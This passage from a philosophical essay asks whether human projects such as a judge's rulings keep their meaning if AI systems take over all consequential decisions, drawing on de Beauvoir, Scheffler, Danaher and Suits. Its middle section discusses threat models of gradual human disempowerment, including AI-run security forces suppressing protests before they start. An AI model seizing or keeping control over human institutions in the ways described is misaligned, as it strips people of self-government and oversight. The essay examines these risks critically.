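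The comparison is misleading about who looks after a tradition, though, because the power that British monarchs lost went to other people. A medieval king who cared about the laws of England has successors today in Parliament and the courts, who revise and defend what he left, while his descendants perform the ceremonies. The tradition of governing survived because other people took it over. In the judge's future, everyone has lost power as the monarchs did, and no human has taken it over.

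Monarchs also kept more than ceremony. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the sovereign had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. The monarch still meets the prime minister regularly in private, and the prime minister may take the advice. Parliament could also give the Crown more power or abolish it, but a humanity sidelined by AI could not make either change to its courts.

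### Changing one kind of control at a time

In the cases so far, AI systems decide everything, nobody can take back the power to decide, and the systems act on their own view of what is good for people. Each pair of rows in the table changes one of these features or how the arrangement began, and the last row changes how much the systems decide. "Custody" here covers public institutions such as the law and includes the ability to revise and defend them.

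| Arrangement | Does custody survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate decisions and can take them back | Yes, if they could really do it | They can overrule the systems, so leaving a decision alone is also their choice |
| People delegate decisions and cannot take them back | No | They can remember, perform and interpret, but their revisions have no effect |
| AI acts on people's considered wishes | Largely, if people do the considering | When argument changes their minds, the law changes too |
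| AI acts on its own view of their good | No | The same argument changes nothing |
| People chose the arrangement by vote | Only until the vote takes effect | The voters made a last decision as custodians, and their grandchildren make none |
| The arrangement came about by drift | No | Custody ended without anyone deciding to end it |
| People keep some domains for themselves | Yes, in those domains | There they can still revise and defend what they inherit |

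In the first row, people may have a right to take back the courts but be unable to use it, because after sixty years nobody alive has decided a real case. The sittings that looked empty would then be useful, since hearing every case in parallel with the AI systems would keep judges in practice. Whether such a hearing is a safeguard or mere ceremony could therefore depend on whether people can take decisions back.

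"Considered wishes" are what people would want after thinking carefully with good information. Suppose that 60 per cent of people want to abolish the judge's rule, and the AI systems predict that after a year of honest debate 70 per cent would want to keep it. Custody requires that the debate take place. If the systems keep the rule because of their prediction, people have influenced the result only by having the minds they have, since nobody has argued for anything or been persuaded. If the systems wait for the debate and follow its outcome, they are acting like a good civil service, and the great-granddaughter has something to do.

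Later people are equally powerless whether control was given up by vote or lost gradually, but Shiffrin's comment suggests why the difference might still matter to someone alive now. If voters heard the case for keeping human courts and gave them up to save lives, the tradition ended for a reason that a judge could respect even if she had voted the other way. But suppose ministries handed over one task after another to save money, then found that they could not get any of them back. The tradition would then have ended for no reason that anyone had considered, and on Shiffrin's account this is the dispiriting kind of ending.

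A society might reserve some domains for people to govern, such as schools and family law, and leave the rest to AI systems. This would help people whose projects fall inside those domains, but it would matter who could redraw the boundary. If the AI systems could take the schools back whenever they judged it best, people would be running them by permission. A teacher planning a curriculum for the next century could not count on her successors having the same freedom.

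### Whether the comfort would last

In every row of the table, the people are comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this comfort could last long once people had lost their influence. In their account, large institutions serve human interests partly because people deliberately influence them, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and partly because the institutions depend on human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

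Anyone with a little money can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for wages, and the customer earns wages too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a motive to provide schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. States that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to respond less to their people. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because an ideology that destroyed its followers had nobody left to spread it.

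If AI systems do the work, collect the taxes, police the streets and pass on the ideas, institutions no longer depend on people. It is hard to repair the damage in one place without making it worse in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody a generous income, people are comfortable but rely completely on a state that no longer relies on them. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would also tend to lose out to competitors that did not.

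Sidelined people have lost both channels, so their comfort depends entirely on what the AI systems aim at and on that aim never changing. Kulveit and colleagues allow, with their idea of relative disempowerment, that people need not become poor at once. But if several AI systems compete for land and energy, a system that devotes resources to human comfort is at a disadvantage against one that devotes less. People's comfort would be secure only if the systems aimed to keep them comfortable and had no such rivals.

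Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave out how people would respond. When the paper appeared in August 2026, some people were already striking, bargaining over the use of AI at work, or trying to spoil the data that AI companies train on. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat society as passive. People have organised against disruptive machines before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the urge to win back a freedom that one feels somebody is taking away. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds because countries differ in their laws and institutions, and therefore doubts that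 everyone would lose influence at the same time.

The paper's title refers to the idea that society may change abruptly before a technological turning point arrives, because people expect it. Their reaction may then delay or prevent the turning point. This complicates the judge's case, which assumes that everyone alive today knows what is coming, because a public that knew would be more likely to resist than one that noticed too late.

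Resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI-run security forces might predict a protest and stop it before it began. Jedlička thinks they pay too little attention to possible conflict, but their point is serious, because the soldiers the Luddites faced could at least have refused to fire.

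Most of Jedlička's mechanisms concern how people would lose power, and they give good reason to doubt that humanity would accept the loss quietly. They are weaker evidence about what would happen afterward. By then a revolt would either succeed, which would show that people had not lost all influence, or bring on a crackdown that left them less safe than before. Lasting comfort without influence therefore requires a population that doesn't rebel and AI systems that stay generous without having to. Both are conceivable, but it would be rash to count on them. People who traded influence for comfort would also give up what they would need to get the comfort back if it failed.

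Peace might become easier to keep over time, since people who had never governed themselves would not feel they had lost anything. The old court would work against this. Every week the great-granddaughter would read out a decision that nobody enforced, reminding visitors in the gallery that people like them used to settle such questions. The better she kept up the tradition, the more likely visitors would be to want that power back, so AI systems that put calm above everything else would have a reason to let the court close.

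## Projects that need free people to take them up

If the AI systems let the old court close, the judge's rulings would still be in a library, where her great-granddaughter could read them. Whether that would satisfy the judge depends on what she needed later people to do with her work. The French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir thought that a person's work needs other people who are free to use it for their own purposes. She gives the best argument for the shaping condition, although she was not thinking about machines.

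De Beauvoir's argument begins in *Pyrrhus and Cyneas* (1946), the English version of an essay she wrote during the German occupation of France. In the old story behind the title, King Pyrrhus lists the countries he will conquer before he rests, and his adviser Cineas asks why he doesn't rest straight away. Anyone who finishes one project only to start another could ask the same question. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, explains that de Beauvoir looked for a goal that could justify every project and did not find one, because people who serve God have to decide for themselves what God wants, and people who serve humanity always end up working for some people against others. She concluded that other people can justify a project by making it a starting point for something else.

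De Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, took the idea further. Whatever I do and leave behind turns into "a stupid and opaque fact" unless I keep building on it, and after my death only other people can do that. Her argument, put together from the two books, runs roughly as follows:

1. A finished piece of work is only a thing. It stays alive while somebody uses it as a starting point for something new.
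2. Its maker will die, and then only other people can use it in this way.
3. They must do so freely and for ends of their own, because nobody can make another person care about a thing.
4. They can do so only if their future is open, so that their actions can change what they inherit.
5. Anyone who wants her work to stay alive after her death therefore needs later people who are free and have an open future.

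A ruling in a closed case has no further effect until a later judge uses it to decide something its author never considered. If later judges can't decide anything, the ruling will have no further effect, even if AI systems preserve every word of it.

### Whether the steps hold

Some finished work seems to have value even if nobody builds on it. A midwife who delivered a baby safely forty years ago did some good that night. A bridge is useful long after its engineer has died, though de Beauvoir could reply that it still depends on the people who cross it, since she thought that people extend a tool's existence by using it. Her claim that work needs others to take it up is most convincing when the work is meant to start something. The judge's work is partly meant to do that, but each ruling also helps a particular family, as the midwife's work did.

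Altshuler raises an objection in the spirit of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If the judge's own commitment can't give her rulings a point, it is hard to see why somebody else's would. He answers that, for de Beauvoir, a project is meaningful because another person *could* take it up, not because someone does. De Beauvoir accepted that free people might ignore a project or use it in ways its maker would hate.

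This makes her argument more plausible and fits the judge's case better. A composer whose songs nobody sings has not failed, as long as people could sing them. The judge could likewise put up with a later court overruling her. But if AI made the decisions, no human court could follow or overrule her.

The judge's colleagues can use her rulings now, and perhaps it is enough that they could build on them for a few years. The judge wanted more than that, and so did de Beauvoir, who thought a person's freedom outlasts death only by continuing through the freedom of others. Still, a judge whose colleagues could build on her work for ten years has had part of what de Beauvoir asked for, so the loss is a matter of degree.

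The requirement that people respond freely is convincing when a project needs a response. Applause from a crowd at gunpoint is worth nothing to a singer. But antibiotics benefit a prisoner with pneumonia as much as anyone else, whatever he thinks of his guards. De Beauvoir's claim that none of the benefits of oppression is a real benefit while the oppressor rules is therefore too strong.

The open future is the part of the argument that matters most for the judge. In *Pyrrhus and Cyneas*, de Beauvoir wanted the people around her to have health, knowledge, well-being and leisure, so that they would not use up their freedom fighting sickness, ignorance and poverty. A slave struggling against slavery, for example, has no time for astronomy. Sidelined people would fit her description very well. Hardly any of them would be poor or overworked, and they could give the judge's rulings more attention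 than any earlier generation could. If de Beauvoir had stopped there, her argument would have supported the flourishing condition.

Her later book requires more, and its description of childhood resembles the sidelined case. A child, de Beauvoir wrote, lives in a world that other people made without him, where customs and values seem as fixed as the sky and the trees. He chooses his games freely and plays them with passion, but he cannot disturb the adults' world, and he feels safe partly because his actions matter so little. She thought that slaves who could not imagine freedom, and women in many societies, were in a similar position. Most children eventually discover that fallible people made the customs and that they will have to help decide their own future. The judge's great-granddaughter may learn at fourteen that AI systems make the law, but she will still have no part in making it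 at forty.

De Beauvoir allowed that people who live this way with no means of escape might assert their freedom perfectly within their situation, since every human situation has limits. She also allowed that they could treat their friends as free and moral people do. She was more critical of comfort, and accused American employers of using sports, gadgets, cars and refrigerators to distract workers from wanting anything more. The great-granddaughter may well live admirably within her limits, but the judge's rulings concern matters outside them.

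Pettersen, a philosopher who writes about de Beauvoir, reads her as extending the opportunity for freedom equally to all. The argument from projects doesn't by itself require everyone to be free. A mathematician may need only a few hundred people who can follow a proof and build on it. If a small elite shared power with the AI systems, the judge might have all the successors her rulings required, while nearly everyone else remained sidelined. There are good moral objections to such an arrangement, but they have little to do with whether her work keeps its meaning.

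### Living on through traces

De Beauvoir denied that wanting successors is selfish. Altshuler counts her as a forerunner of Scheffler because she too thought present projects need later people to have a point, although she held that those people must be free as well as exist. He also names the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who warned in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy people's hope of living on in their works. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler defends a view closer to Morgenthau's, arguing that people care about the collective afterlife largely because it gives them a modest way to survive.

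Altshuler's evidence is that people want to leave traces that express something about who they were, such as children, paintings or buildings. The philosopher Robert Nozick remarked that hair and nail clippings are not enough. Altshuler then borrows Derek Parfit's theory that a person's survival consists of connections between mental states, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and that it comes in degrees. Death breaks the most direct connections, but other people may still remember the dead person, have thoughts that hers influenced, and act on her advice.

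Michael Slote objected that a book is not literally part of its author. Altshuler replies that people's concern for the future could still come from a wish to survive, even if that wish rests on a mistake.

If the judge wants this kind of survival, she needs much less than de Beauvoir thought. Even with no say in the law, her great-granddaughter can remember her, think thoughts that began in the rulings, and follow her advice at home, though not in public. AI systems trained on the rulings might carry the judge's reasoning forward in more detail than any human reader could, but Altshuler requires a trace to produce further experiences, and it is uncertain whether AI systems have experiences.

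The wish to survive explains why people want to be remembered, but it doesn't explain as well why they want others to change their work. Altshuler partly answers this by suggesting, following Scheffler, that people want to live on without being stuck with themselves for ever. Successors who alter a person's work would satisfy that wish better than a perfect archive. But the judge may want later judges to correct her simply because some of her rulings are probably wrong.

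### How much freedom uptake needs

Uptake is someone's free decision to continue, change or build on what another person began. People can still do a lot of this when AI makes the decisions. Suppose a composer writes a lullaby. In 2150 a father sings it to his daughter, forgets the third verse and makes up another, which she later teaches to her own children. The composer could hardly hope for more, because lullabies are written for families to sing. The family can go on singing it even if the AI systems drop it from every public archive.

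People could also keep improving recipes if AI made the decisions. Altshuler mentions Cajun cooking and beer brewing as pursuits that people may start for fun and later hope others will carry on. A brewer with no say in AI's decisions can still spoil batches, improve an old recipe and argue about it with his neighbours. He depends on AI systems for his hops, as brewers now depend on farmers and shops, but he doesn't need anyone else to approve of the beer.

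Mathematics is a mixed case. An amateur can work through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, see why it works and look for another proof. AI systems may already have every proof she will ever find, but her understanding is still her own, and it starts from Euclid's reasoning. De Beauvoir would have sympathised with the amateur, since she thought mathematicians ordinarily care about mathematics and not its uses. But she also thought that the aim of each scientific discovery is to make new discoveries possible.

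A research programme is hard for an amateur to take part in, because it needs people who decide which questions come next, build instruments to answer them, and drop a line of work when the results are bad. A sidelined astronomer can watch stars from her garden, but she can't choose where the large telescopes point, and nothing she finds will change the plan. The AI systems could give her a make-believe programme with its own budget and conferences, but de Beauvoir thought few punishments were worse than pointless work. She mentioned the revolts in Italy in September 1946, when the authorities set unemployed people to breaking stones that nobody wanted.

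People take up a constitution by amending it or by using it to stop a government from doing something. If AI made the decisions, a chess club could still copy the constitution's article on fair hearings into its rules for expelling members. The person who wrote the article might be pleased, but she meant it to restrain people with power over everyone, and a chess club doesn't have that power.

Sidelined people can take up a city more fully than a constitution. They can play football in the market square, turn a bandstand into an open-air cinema and hold weddings on a bridge without permission from the planner's successors. They can't move a tram line or decide which streets to pull down. De Beauvoir insisted that such choices involve real sacrifice, and wrote that nothing could restore the old port of Marseilles once it had gone. People who take over a city normally have to decide what they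 are willing to lose, but here the AI systems make that decision and the residents only find out the result.

Local uptake is therefore enough when one person or a willing group can carry out a project on their own, but not when the project has to impose obligations on strangers or direct shared resources.

De Beauvoir's remarks about Portugal under the dictator António Salazar might make someone suspicious even of the lullaby. She complained that the regime encouraged folk dances and regional costumes everywhere, but "they never open a school". She admired the dances where peasants had invented them as an escape from drudgery, and thought them worthless when performers revived them for indifferent tourists. The father in 2150 passes that test because he sings out of love for his daughter and the song, even if the AI systems are pleased to see him harmlessly occupied. Salazar's Portugal is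 a better warning to the planner and the astronomer, who might mistake a lively culture in people's homes for a continuation of their own work.

### Successors that people build

AI systems would continue the research programme and the city. De Beauvoir would find it awkward to say whether they could count as successors or only as causes of what happens next. She held that things never oppress people. A flood may ruin a plan, but "only man can be an enemy for man". If AI systems are things, they can neither oppress anyone nor freely take up a project, but if they are free beings, they might do both.

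Even if the AI systems are only things, the judge's future doesn't necessarily resemble a flood. De Beauvoir warned that oppressors like to pass off what they do as nature. The people who built the AI systems and handed over the courts would have closed the future for everyone born later. After three generations, though, they would all be dead, and the people living with that closed future would have nobody to rebel against.

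John Danaher is more hopeful about the other possibility. His definition of the collective afterlife refers to "human-like beings" and leaves out Scheffler's requirement that they be human. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses this definition to argue that people have reason to build some of their own successors:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in present lives.
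2. People have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that the sources of meaning in their lives will last.
3. They therefore have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to provide an afterlife that sustains meaning.
5. People therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher does not claim that this reason outweighs every other, and he would accept human and artificial generations continuing side by side. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds himself a daughter. Artificial offspring must perceive and deal with the world roughly as people do, share many of our values, and be willing to build on our knowledge, art and traditions. But they should be sturdier than people. They would not fall ill or tire, and because they would need no air or water, they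 could carry human projects to other solar systems. Making them would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy.

He also says their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because much cleverer beings might stop caring about our projects. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his argument to console the judge, because systems that can run every court, laboratory and economy better than people do are probably well past that limit. A very large number of fast systems with ordinary abilities might also outperform people, but they would still have to care about the same things as people.

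The step from existing meaning to artificial offspring also depends on the change in the definition. Scheffler's thought experiments are about the loss of human beings. If people need their successors to be human, artificial ones wouldn't meet that need, however long they lasted. Danaher argues that the infertility scenario points to shared characteristics, because people in it grieve over unrelated strangers. But those strangers would still be human, so the scenario shows that people don't need later generations to be their own descendants and leaves open whether they need them to be human.

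He also reruns the doomsday scenario with a next generation made up entirely of beings like Data, and thinks you would feel a similar despair. Perhaps you would, but they would be the only successors you had, so your despair wouldn't show that they were as good as human ones. A better test would be how people felt if the artificial beings survived and human beings died out. In his note on nonhuman persons, Scheffler doubted that this would seem as good as human survival.

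In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli shows that whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what we are. If each of us is essentially a human animal, none could, but if each of us is essentially a mind, some perhaps could. Sauchelli imagines descendants who have evolved into a new species but can still understand most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Many people would hesitate to call that our extinction.

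Altshuler's view of culture partly supports this. Like Kauppinen, he thinks a future whose people had no link to our culture would look much like doomsday. When cultures merge gradually, as they do through immigration, newcomers can use what earlier residents made. AI systems that learned from human writing would have at least some of that continuity. The judge might reasonably see more of her own work in a system that had argued with her rulings than in distant people who had never heard of courts.

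But Scheffler's doubt is partly about affection, which continuity of ideas doesn't address. The judge can more easily imagine sitting at her great-granddaughter's kitchen table than feeling at home among beings with no domestic life, however well they understand the law of searches.

### People in one place and uptake in another

The judge doesn't have to choose between the two, because both exist in her future. Her great-granddaughter supplies the kitchen table, and AI systems continue the law. Danaher's idea of two parallel lines might seem to make this the best arrangement. Suppose, for illustration, that the human line has an 80 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years and the artificial line has a 70 per cent chance. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 94 per cent.

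That sum leaves out how the lines affect each other. Danaher considers the worry that superior artificial beings might claim a superior status. He is encouraged by disability rights, where people have come to reject differences in ability as a reason for unequal treatment. He hopes the two populations will live together as equals, whereas sidelined people would live alongside the AI systems without being their equals.

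Some projects are not harmed if AI continues the work and people receive the results. A cancer researcher needs someone to continue the search and patients who recover, but the patients have never had to do the research themselves. A physicist who wants to know what dark matter is may be content if AI systems find the answer and people marvel at it.

Imagine instead a baker who leaves her shop to her grandchildren. They live well on the profits, and a hired manager improves the bread every year. Many bakers would be delighted, but one who had hoped her grandchildren would be bakers might be less so. Still, the grandchildren own the shop and can dismiss the manager or take up baking themselves. If they could do neither, they would no longer be a family of bakers, even though the family and the bakery had both survived.

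The judge is in a similar position. In a self-governing country, someone whose home the police have searched may complain to a neighbour, join a jury, vote or become a lawyer, and she brings what she learned from the search to each of these. The people who live under the law are also the people who change it. AI systems might ask her about the search and improve the rule in response, perhaps more quickly than a parliament would. But she would only be supplying information, and the AI systems would decide what to make of it. If a law is meant to let people settle how the police may treat them, it isn't enough for humans to live under it while AI systems revise it.

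They come closest if the AI systems do more than execute a task. To take up the judge's work in de Beauvoir's sense, a system would need ends of its own and the ability to turn the work down. A program that applies her rule because somebody told it to is carrying out an order. The system would also have to value the work it continued. Danaher would judge this by behaviour, as with sentience, because we can't observe other people's consciousness either. But we also know that other people have brains like ours. A system trained on human writing might talk convincingly about privacy whether or not it cared about anything.

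The system must also have some use for what it inherits. De Beauvoir thought an already complete God would leave no room for human projects, since nobody can bring about what already exists. An AI system that could work out the whole law of searches in a second would be rather like that God. It might keep the judge's rulings out of courtesy, as an adult keeps a child's drawing, but it would not build on them. De Beauvoir wanted her successors to be peers who would use what she had done and go beyond it.

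Suppose the AI systems argued about the judge's rulings, changed their minds, and sometimes found an idea in the rulings that was new to all of them. The judge would then have successors in the law, and de Beauvoir could no longer say that her work had become a mere thing. But beings free enough to take up the law would also be free enough to share it. If they kept every decision to themselves, they would be oppressing the great-granddaughter in de Beauvoir's sense, and they might well be using the judge's own rulings to do it.

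## Ongoing human history as the setting for present values

De Beauvoir started from particular pieces of work, such as the judge's rulings, and asked who could build on them. Scheffler also made a much wider claim, that humanity as an "ongoing historical project" is the frame of reference for most of our judgments about what matters. This claim covers people who never hope to leave anything behind.

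Scheffler thought that people form their values against a background assumption that human life matters and has a history longer than anyone's own. He thought this was true even of people who prefer solitary pursuits and have no wish to contribute to society. A man who collects beetles and shows them to nobody would be an example. Such people rarely notice the assumption because it is so familiar, but Scheffler thought that if they lost it, their sense of what is important would start to erode, even if what they value is private. Without a human future, he believed, even the idea that things matter would lose its secure place in our thinking.

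Human extinction would end the ongoing history in which present projects are set. If humanity survived but AI made the decisions, there would still be new generations, so at least part of that setting would remain. Whether that part is enough for present projects to keep their meaning depends on whether people must shape history themselves or need only live through it.

### Making history and living through it

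The best argument that human history would remain the setting for people's values if AI made the decisions is based on what that setting does for an ordinary person. It helps her understand her place in time. She knows what counts as a long life, that old people remember things she never saw, and that the children on her street will probably outlive her. People would still know all this if they no longer made the decisions. Much of human history also consists of things that nobody decided. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and no historian would say that human history stopped while it lasted.

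Suppose a successor to Scheffler's historian of Bulgaria writes about the country between 2100 and 2200, when AI systems make every important decision. She has plenty of material, including songs, feuds, football and perhaps a religious revival. She can also describe how taxes and courts changed, but no human being will have changed them. Bulgarians still had a history during nearly five centuries of Ottoman rule. But the Ottoman officials were human, so human beings were still making the region's history, even if few of them were Bulgarian.

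On the other hand, Scheffler's word "project" suggests that people must do more than live through history. The Gulf Stream is ongoing, but it isn't a project, because nobody is carrying it out. One word is weak evidence, though, and his account of valuing gives a better argument.

Scheffler held that people who value a thing acquire a stake in what happens to it. Valuing is risky because they can lose what they value, whereas someone who valued nothing would have nothing to fear from an asteroid. It is also "proprietary", because they claim the authority to judge how the future should go. He described valuing as an attempt to control time. Things come and go, but people decide what matters regardless of the passage of time.

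A defender of the shaping condition could build on this. If people lay a claim to the future when they value something, and do so as members of a practice they expect to outlast them, then somebody in that practice should be able to act on the claim. If AI made the decisions, nobody could, at least in law, science or the economy. Part of the practice that is the setting for present values would then have lost its point.

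The weak step is from judging to acting. Scheffler wrote of the authority to make judgments about the future, and people can have that without any power to enforce them. A prisoner can be right that the court wronged him even while he is locked up. Scheffler quoted the ancient Greek thinker Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things, but measuring things doesn't require controlling them. People without power could still judge the law by human standards and find it bad. After generations like this they might value public things less fully, but that doubt hardly applies to private life.

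Wallace's richer idea of humanity may help the defender less than it seems to. He suggests that we care about people's engagement with value *as agents*, as well as the particular values they have engaged with. People who could admire their laws but not make them would have lost some of that engagement. But people also engage with value as agents when they bring up a child or rehearse a quartet, and they could still do both if AI made the decisions.

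History can therefore seemingly serve as the setting for present values as long as people live through it and live reasonably well. The beetle collector could go on as before, and so could most cooks and parents. Scheffler's evidence can't support a stronger requirement, because it comes from imagined futures in which nobody is born. The judge is in a different position because her project helps shape history, and she needs others to carry on that kind of work.

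### Feeling at home in a later society

Few people want to outlive everyone they love, partly because they would rather be spared the grief. Scheffler thought people also find it comforting, though he admitted this sounds odd, that death will take them from an ongoing network of relationships, because they can then imagine returning and picking up where they left off. The future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a room full of strangers. He doubted that a nonhuman species could give us this personalised relation to the future.

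Friends and children can provide it for only a few decades, but a nation or a church may do so for centuries, long after a particular member has been forgotten. Scheffler compared us to Moses, who saw the Promised Land knowing he would never enter it.

Suppose the judge comes back for one dinner in 2150. A pie has burnt, a small boy refuses his beans, and two cousins aren't speaking. She feels at home within minutes. Then she asks about the new law on searches, and her great-granddaughter explains it clearly, as she might describe tomorrow's weather. Some people at the table like the law and some dislike it, but nobody plans to do anything about it. When the judge asks who their best lawyers are, they don't quite understand why she wants to know.

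So the judge could feel at home among people who decide nothing, but only in some of her roles. Scheffler wrote of keeping a social identity in the world of the future, and most people have several. As a great-grandmother she would still have a place in the family, and if she plays the violin she could play with them. As a judge she would meet people who admire what she did, but no colleagues. A trade unionist or a campaigner for voting rights would feel this more sharply, because the people she imagined joining after her death were trying to change something.

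How much ongoing human history matters to a person may depend on how she thinks of her own life. Cholbi connects Scheffler's idea to a distinction drawn by the philosopher Galen Strawson. People with a *Narrative* outlook experience themselves as the same self in the distant past and future, and understand their lives as stories, with tensions that build up and are resolved. They usually die before they can finish the story. On Cholbi's reading of Scheffler, later generations can give a life some closure by preserving its values, and our lives are then redeemed "through the grace of others".

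In the judge's future, AI systems finish her legal story, and the ending may be good. Some novelists would want a brilliant stranger to finish an abandoned manuscript, while others would prefer a friend who wrote less well. The judge's family can finish a different part of her story by telling their children how stubborn she was and what she cared about.

People with an *Episodic* outlook have little sense that their present self existed long ago or will exist later. Because they don't need their lives to form a story, they don't need anyone to finish it. For them, time matters mainly because good things can happen in it. Cholbi argues that they could still regret human extinction, because a longer human future would probably contain more good.

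An Episodic judge might be delighted with sidelined humanity. She would see centuries of safe and affectionate lives, and would want to know whether the AI systems ruled well. She might still think a self-governing world was better, as a world with more music might be, but she wouldn't feel that anyone had cut her own work short. If many people are like her, the shaping condition is true of only some people's projects, because of how those people relate to time. Cholbi knew of no systematic studies of how common the two outlooks are.

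He also doubts that valuing something requires wanting it to last. Childhood is valuable, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child. Someone could likewise see human self-government as a good stage that need not go on for ever. The comparison is awkward, though, because children gain control over their lives as they grow up, while humanity would lose control by leaving self-government behind.

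### Whether life would turn into play

If AI systems make every decision of consequence, perhaps people are left with a kind of game. Scheffler described games as "self-contained bubbles of significance". A Monopoly player cares a great deal about her hotel while she plays, and the real house she hopes to buy has no bearing on the game. Games are restful because their rules make clear what matters and the players know that none of it matters outside the game.

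He guessed that people in an infertile world might either stop playing, because they would have so little left to rest from, or play more, because a pretence of significance would be the best they could get. In P. D. James's novel, people fuss over dolls and pets because there are no babies.

People sidelined by AI would still have serious activities to rest from. A woman who sits up all night with a friend whose marriage is ending isn't playing, because whether the friend gets through it matters outside any set of rules. Chess and Monopoly would presumably please people as much as they do now. The guess about dolls fits public life better. People who no longer had real elections might hold pretend ones, with speeches and rosettes.

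But they would have to set these up. Chess players' moves decide who wins, but nothing sidelined people did would decide what happened to taxes. They would follow news about taxes as people watch a match between others. They could make a game of politics by founding a model parliament whose members compete for a cup. Private life would therefore stay serious, but public life would become something to watch unless people made it into a game.

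Serious activities have become sports before. In 1363 Edward III ordered able-bodied Englishmen to practise archery on feast days because his armies depended on archers. Their descendants now shoot at targets for fun. A medieval archery teacher might be pleased to see the clubs, and he need not worry that the country's defence had been abandoned, since other people now handle it with other weapons. The law of searches could also survive in excellent mock trials, but these, like the sittings of 2150, would only imitate people deciding together how the police may treat them.

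The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that a life of games could be the best life. In his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she agrees to use a club. In Suits's Utopia, machines read people's minds and supply whatever they want. Nobody has to do one thing to get another, and only games are left. A man who builds a house by hand is playing at carpentry, because he could have had one by wishing for it. The Grasshopper concludes that game playing is the ideal of existence.

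Some critics reply that people today can't judge whether a utopia of game-playing would be ideal, because its culture would be too unlike their own. Competition is also a problem, since a utopia shouldn't be full of losers. The players might have to cooperate instead, for example by seeing how long they can keep a ball in the air. That resembles Scheffler's picture of humanity, which has to keep going but needs no final victory. If AI made humanity's decisions, though, people would be like players watching a machine keep the ball up, which would be a strange way to play the game.

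Suits had doubts of his own. Near the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper has a vision in which some of the utopians decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They turn their neighbours against the machines and finally outlaw the machines. After a while, everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for human survival.

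The judge would notice the utopians' ban on the machines. If they could impose it, they had effective influence all along and had chosen to use it to play games. Sidelined people could reach the same conclusion about their lives but would be unable to act on it. So Suits shows at most that people can live well when nobody needs their work, not that they can live well without a say in decisions.

### Being needed and having a say

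Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture depict an interstellar society whose people live for about four hundred years in perfect health. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and main settlements. According to a passage from *Consider Phlebas*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the Culture can itself satisfy every desire except "the urge not to feel useless", which its machines share. So it sends agents to reform less advanced civilisations, and these good works are its only justification for its easy life. Banks leaves room for doubt by introducing the Culture through an enemy who thinks it puts an end to life's meaning.

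The hero of another of the novels, *The Player of Games*, is a bored champion who travels to an empire that chooses its rulers through a complicated game. He plays so well that he helps to bring the empire down. Then a machine tells him that he has been used. He changed the course of history, but he did not choose what the change would be.

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's central fault is the Minds themselves, and he compares them to the lion Aslan in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he could have done it without them. Yudkowsky expects that you would prefer to have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character. In his view people "need to be needed", and giving them small roles that a Mind could instantly fill better won't help. Rescuing others can't give life a lasting meaning either, since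 one day there will be nobody left to rescue.

He would either keep superintelligences out of people's lives or give people a different emotional makeup. He would also like humans to grow gradually into Minds. One reader objected that someone would inevitably grow fastest and take the main role from everyone else. Another thought that the Culture's people need the Minds to protect them from humans who seek glory through war.

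Yudkowsky's question resembles the fair test of the judge's case, because comfort stays the same while who is in charge changes. But it is only about preference, and people can prefer a house with a sea view without thinking that life inland is meaningless. It also removes the Minds' superior intelligence and their control at the same time.

An Aslan who only gave advice, like the advisory AI systems in the judge's test, would still be the wisest creature in Narnia, but the children would be leading the war. If he instead made every decision but could not win unless the four of them stood on four particular stones, they would be indispensable and still have no say. The judge's great-granddaughter has no say in public decisions either, but plenty of people may need her, including her small son, who will want only her if he has a nightmare.

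Yudkowsky argued against building a *sentient* superintelligence, meaning one that has experiences, partly because people would no longer be the main characters. AI systems without experiences could hardly be characters at all. But if such systems decided the law, people still wouldn't be the main characters, because nobody would be, and they would lack the chance to make their own destiny, which Yudkowsky wants them to have.

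In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of this condition. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs, and a good culture of leisure can make up for that. In *deep redundancy*, even exercise and study are pointless, because tiny robots can train your muscles while you sleep and an AI system can edit a new language into your brain.

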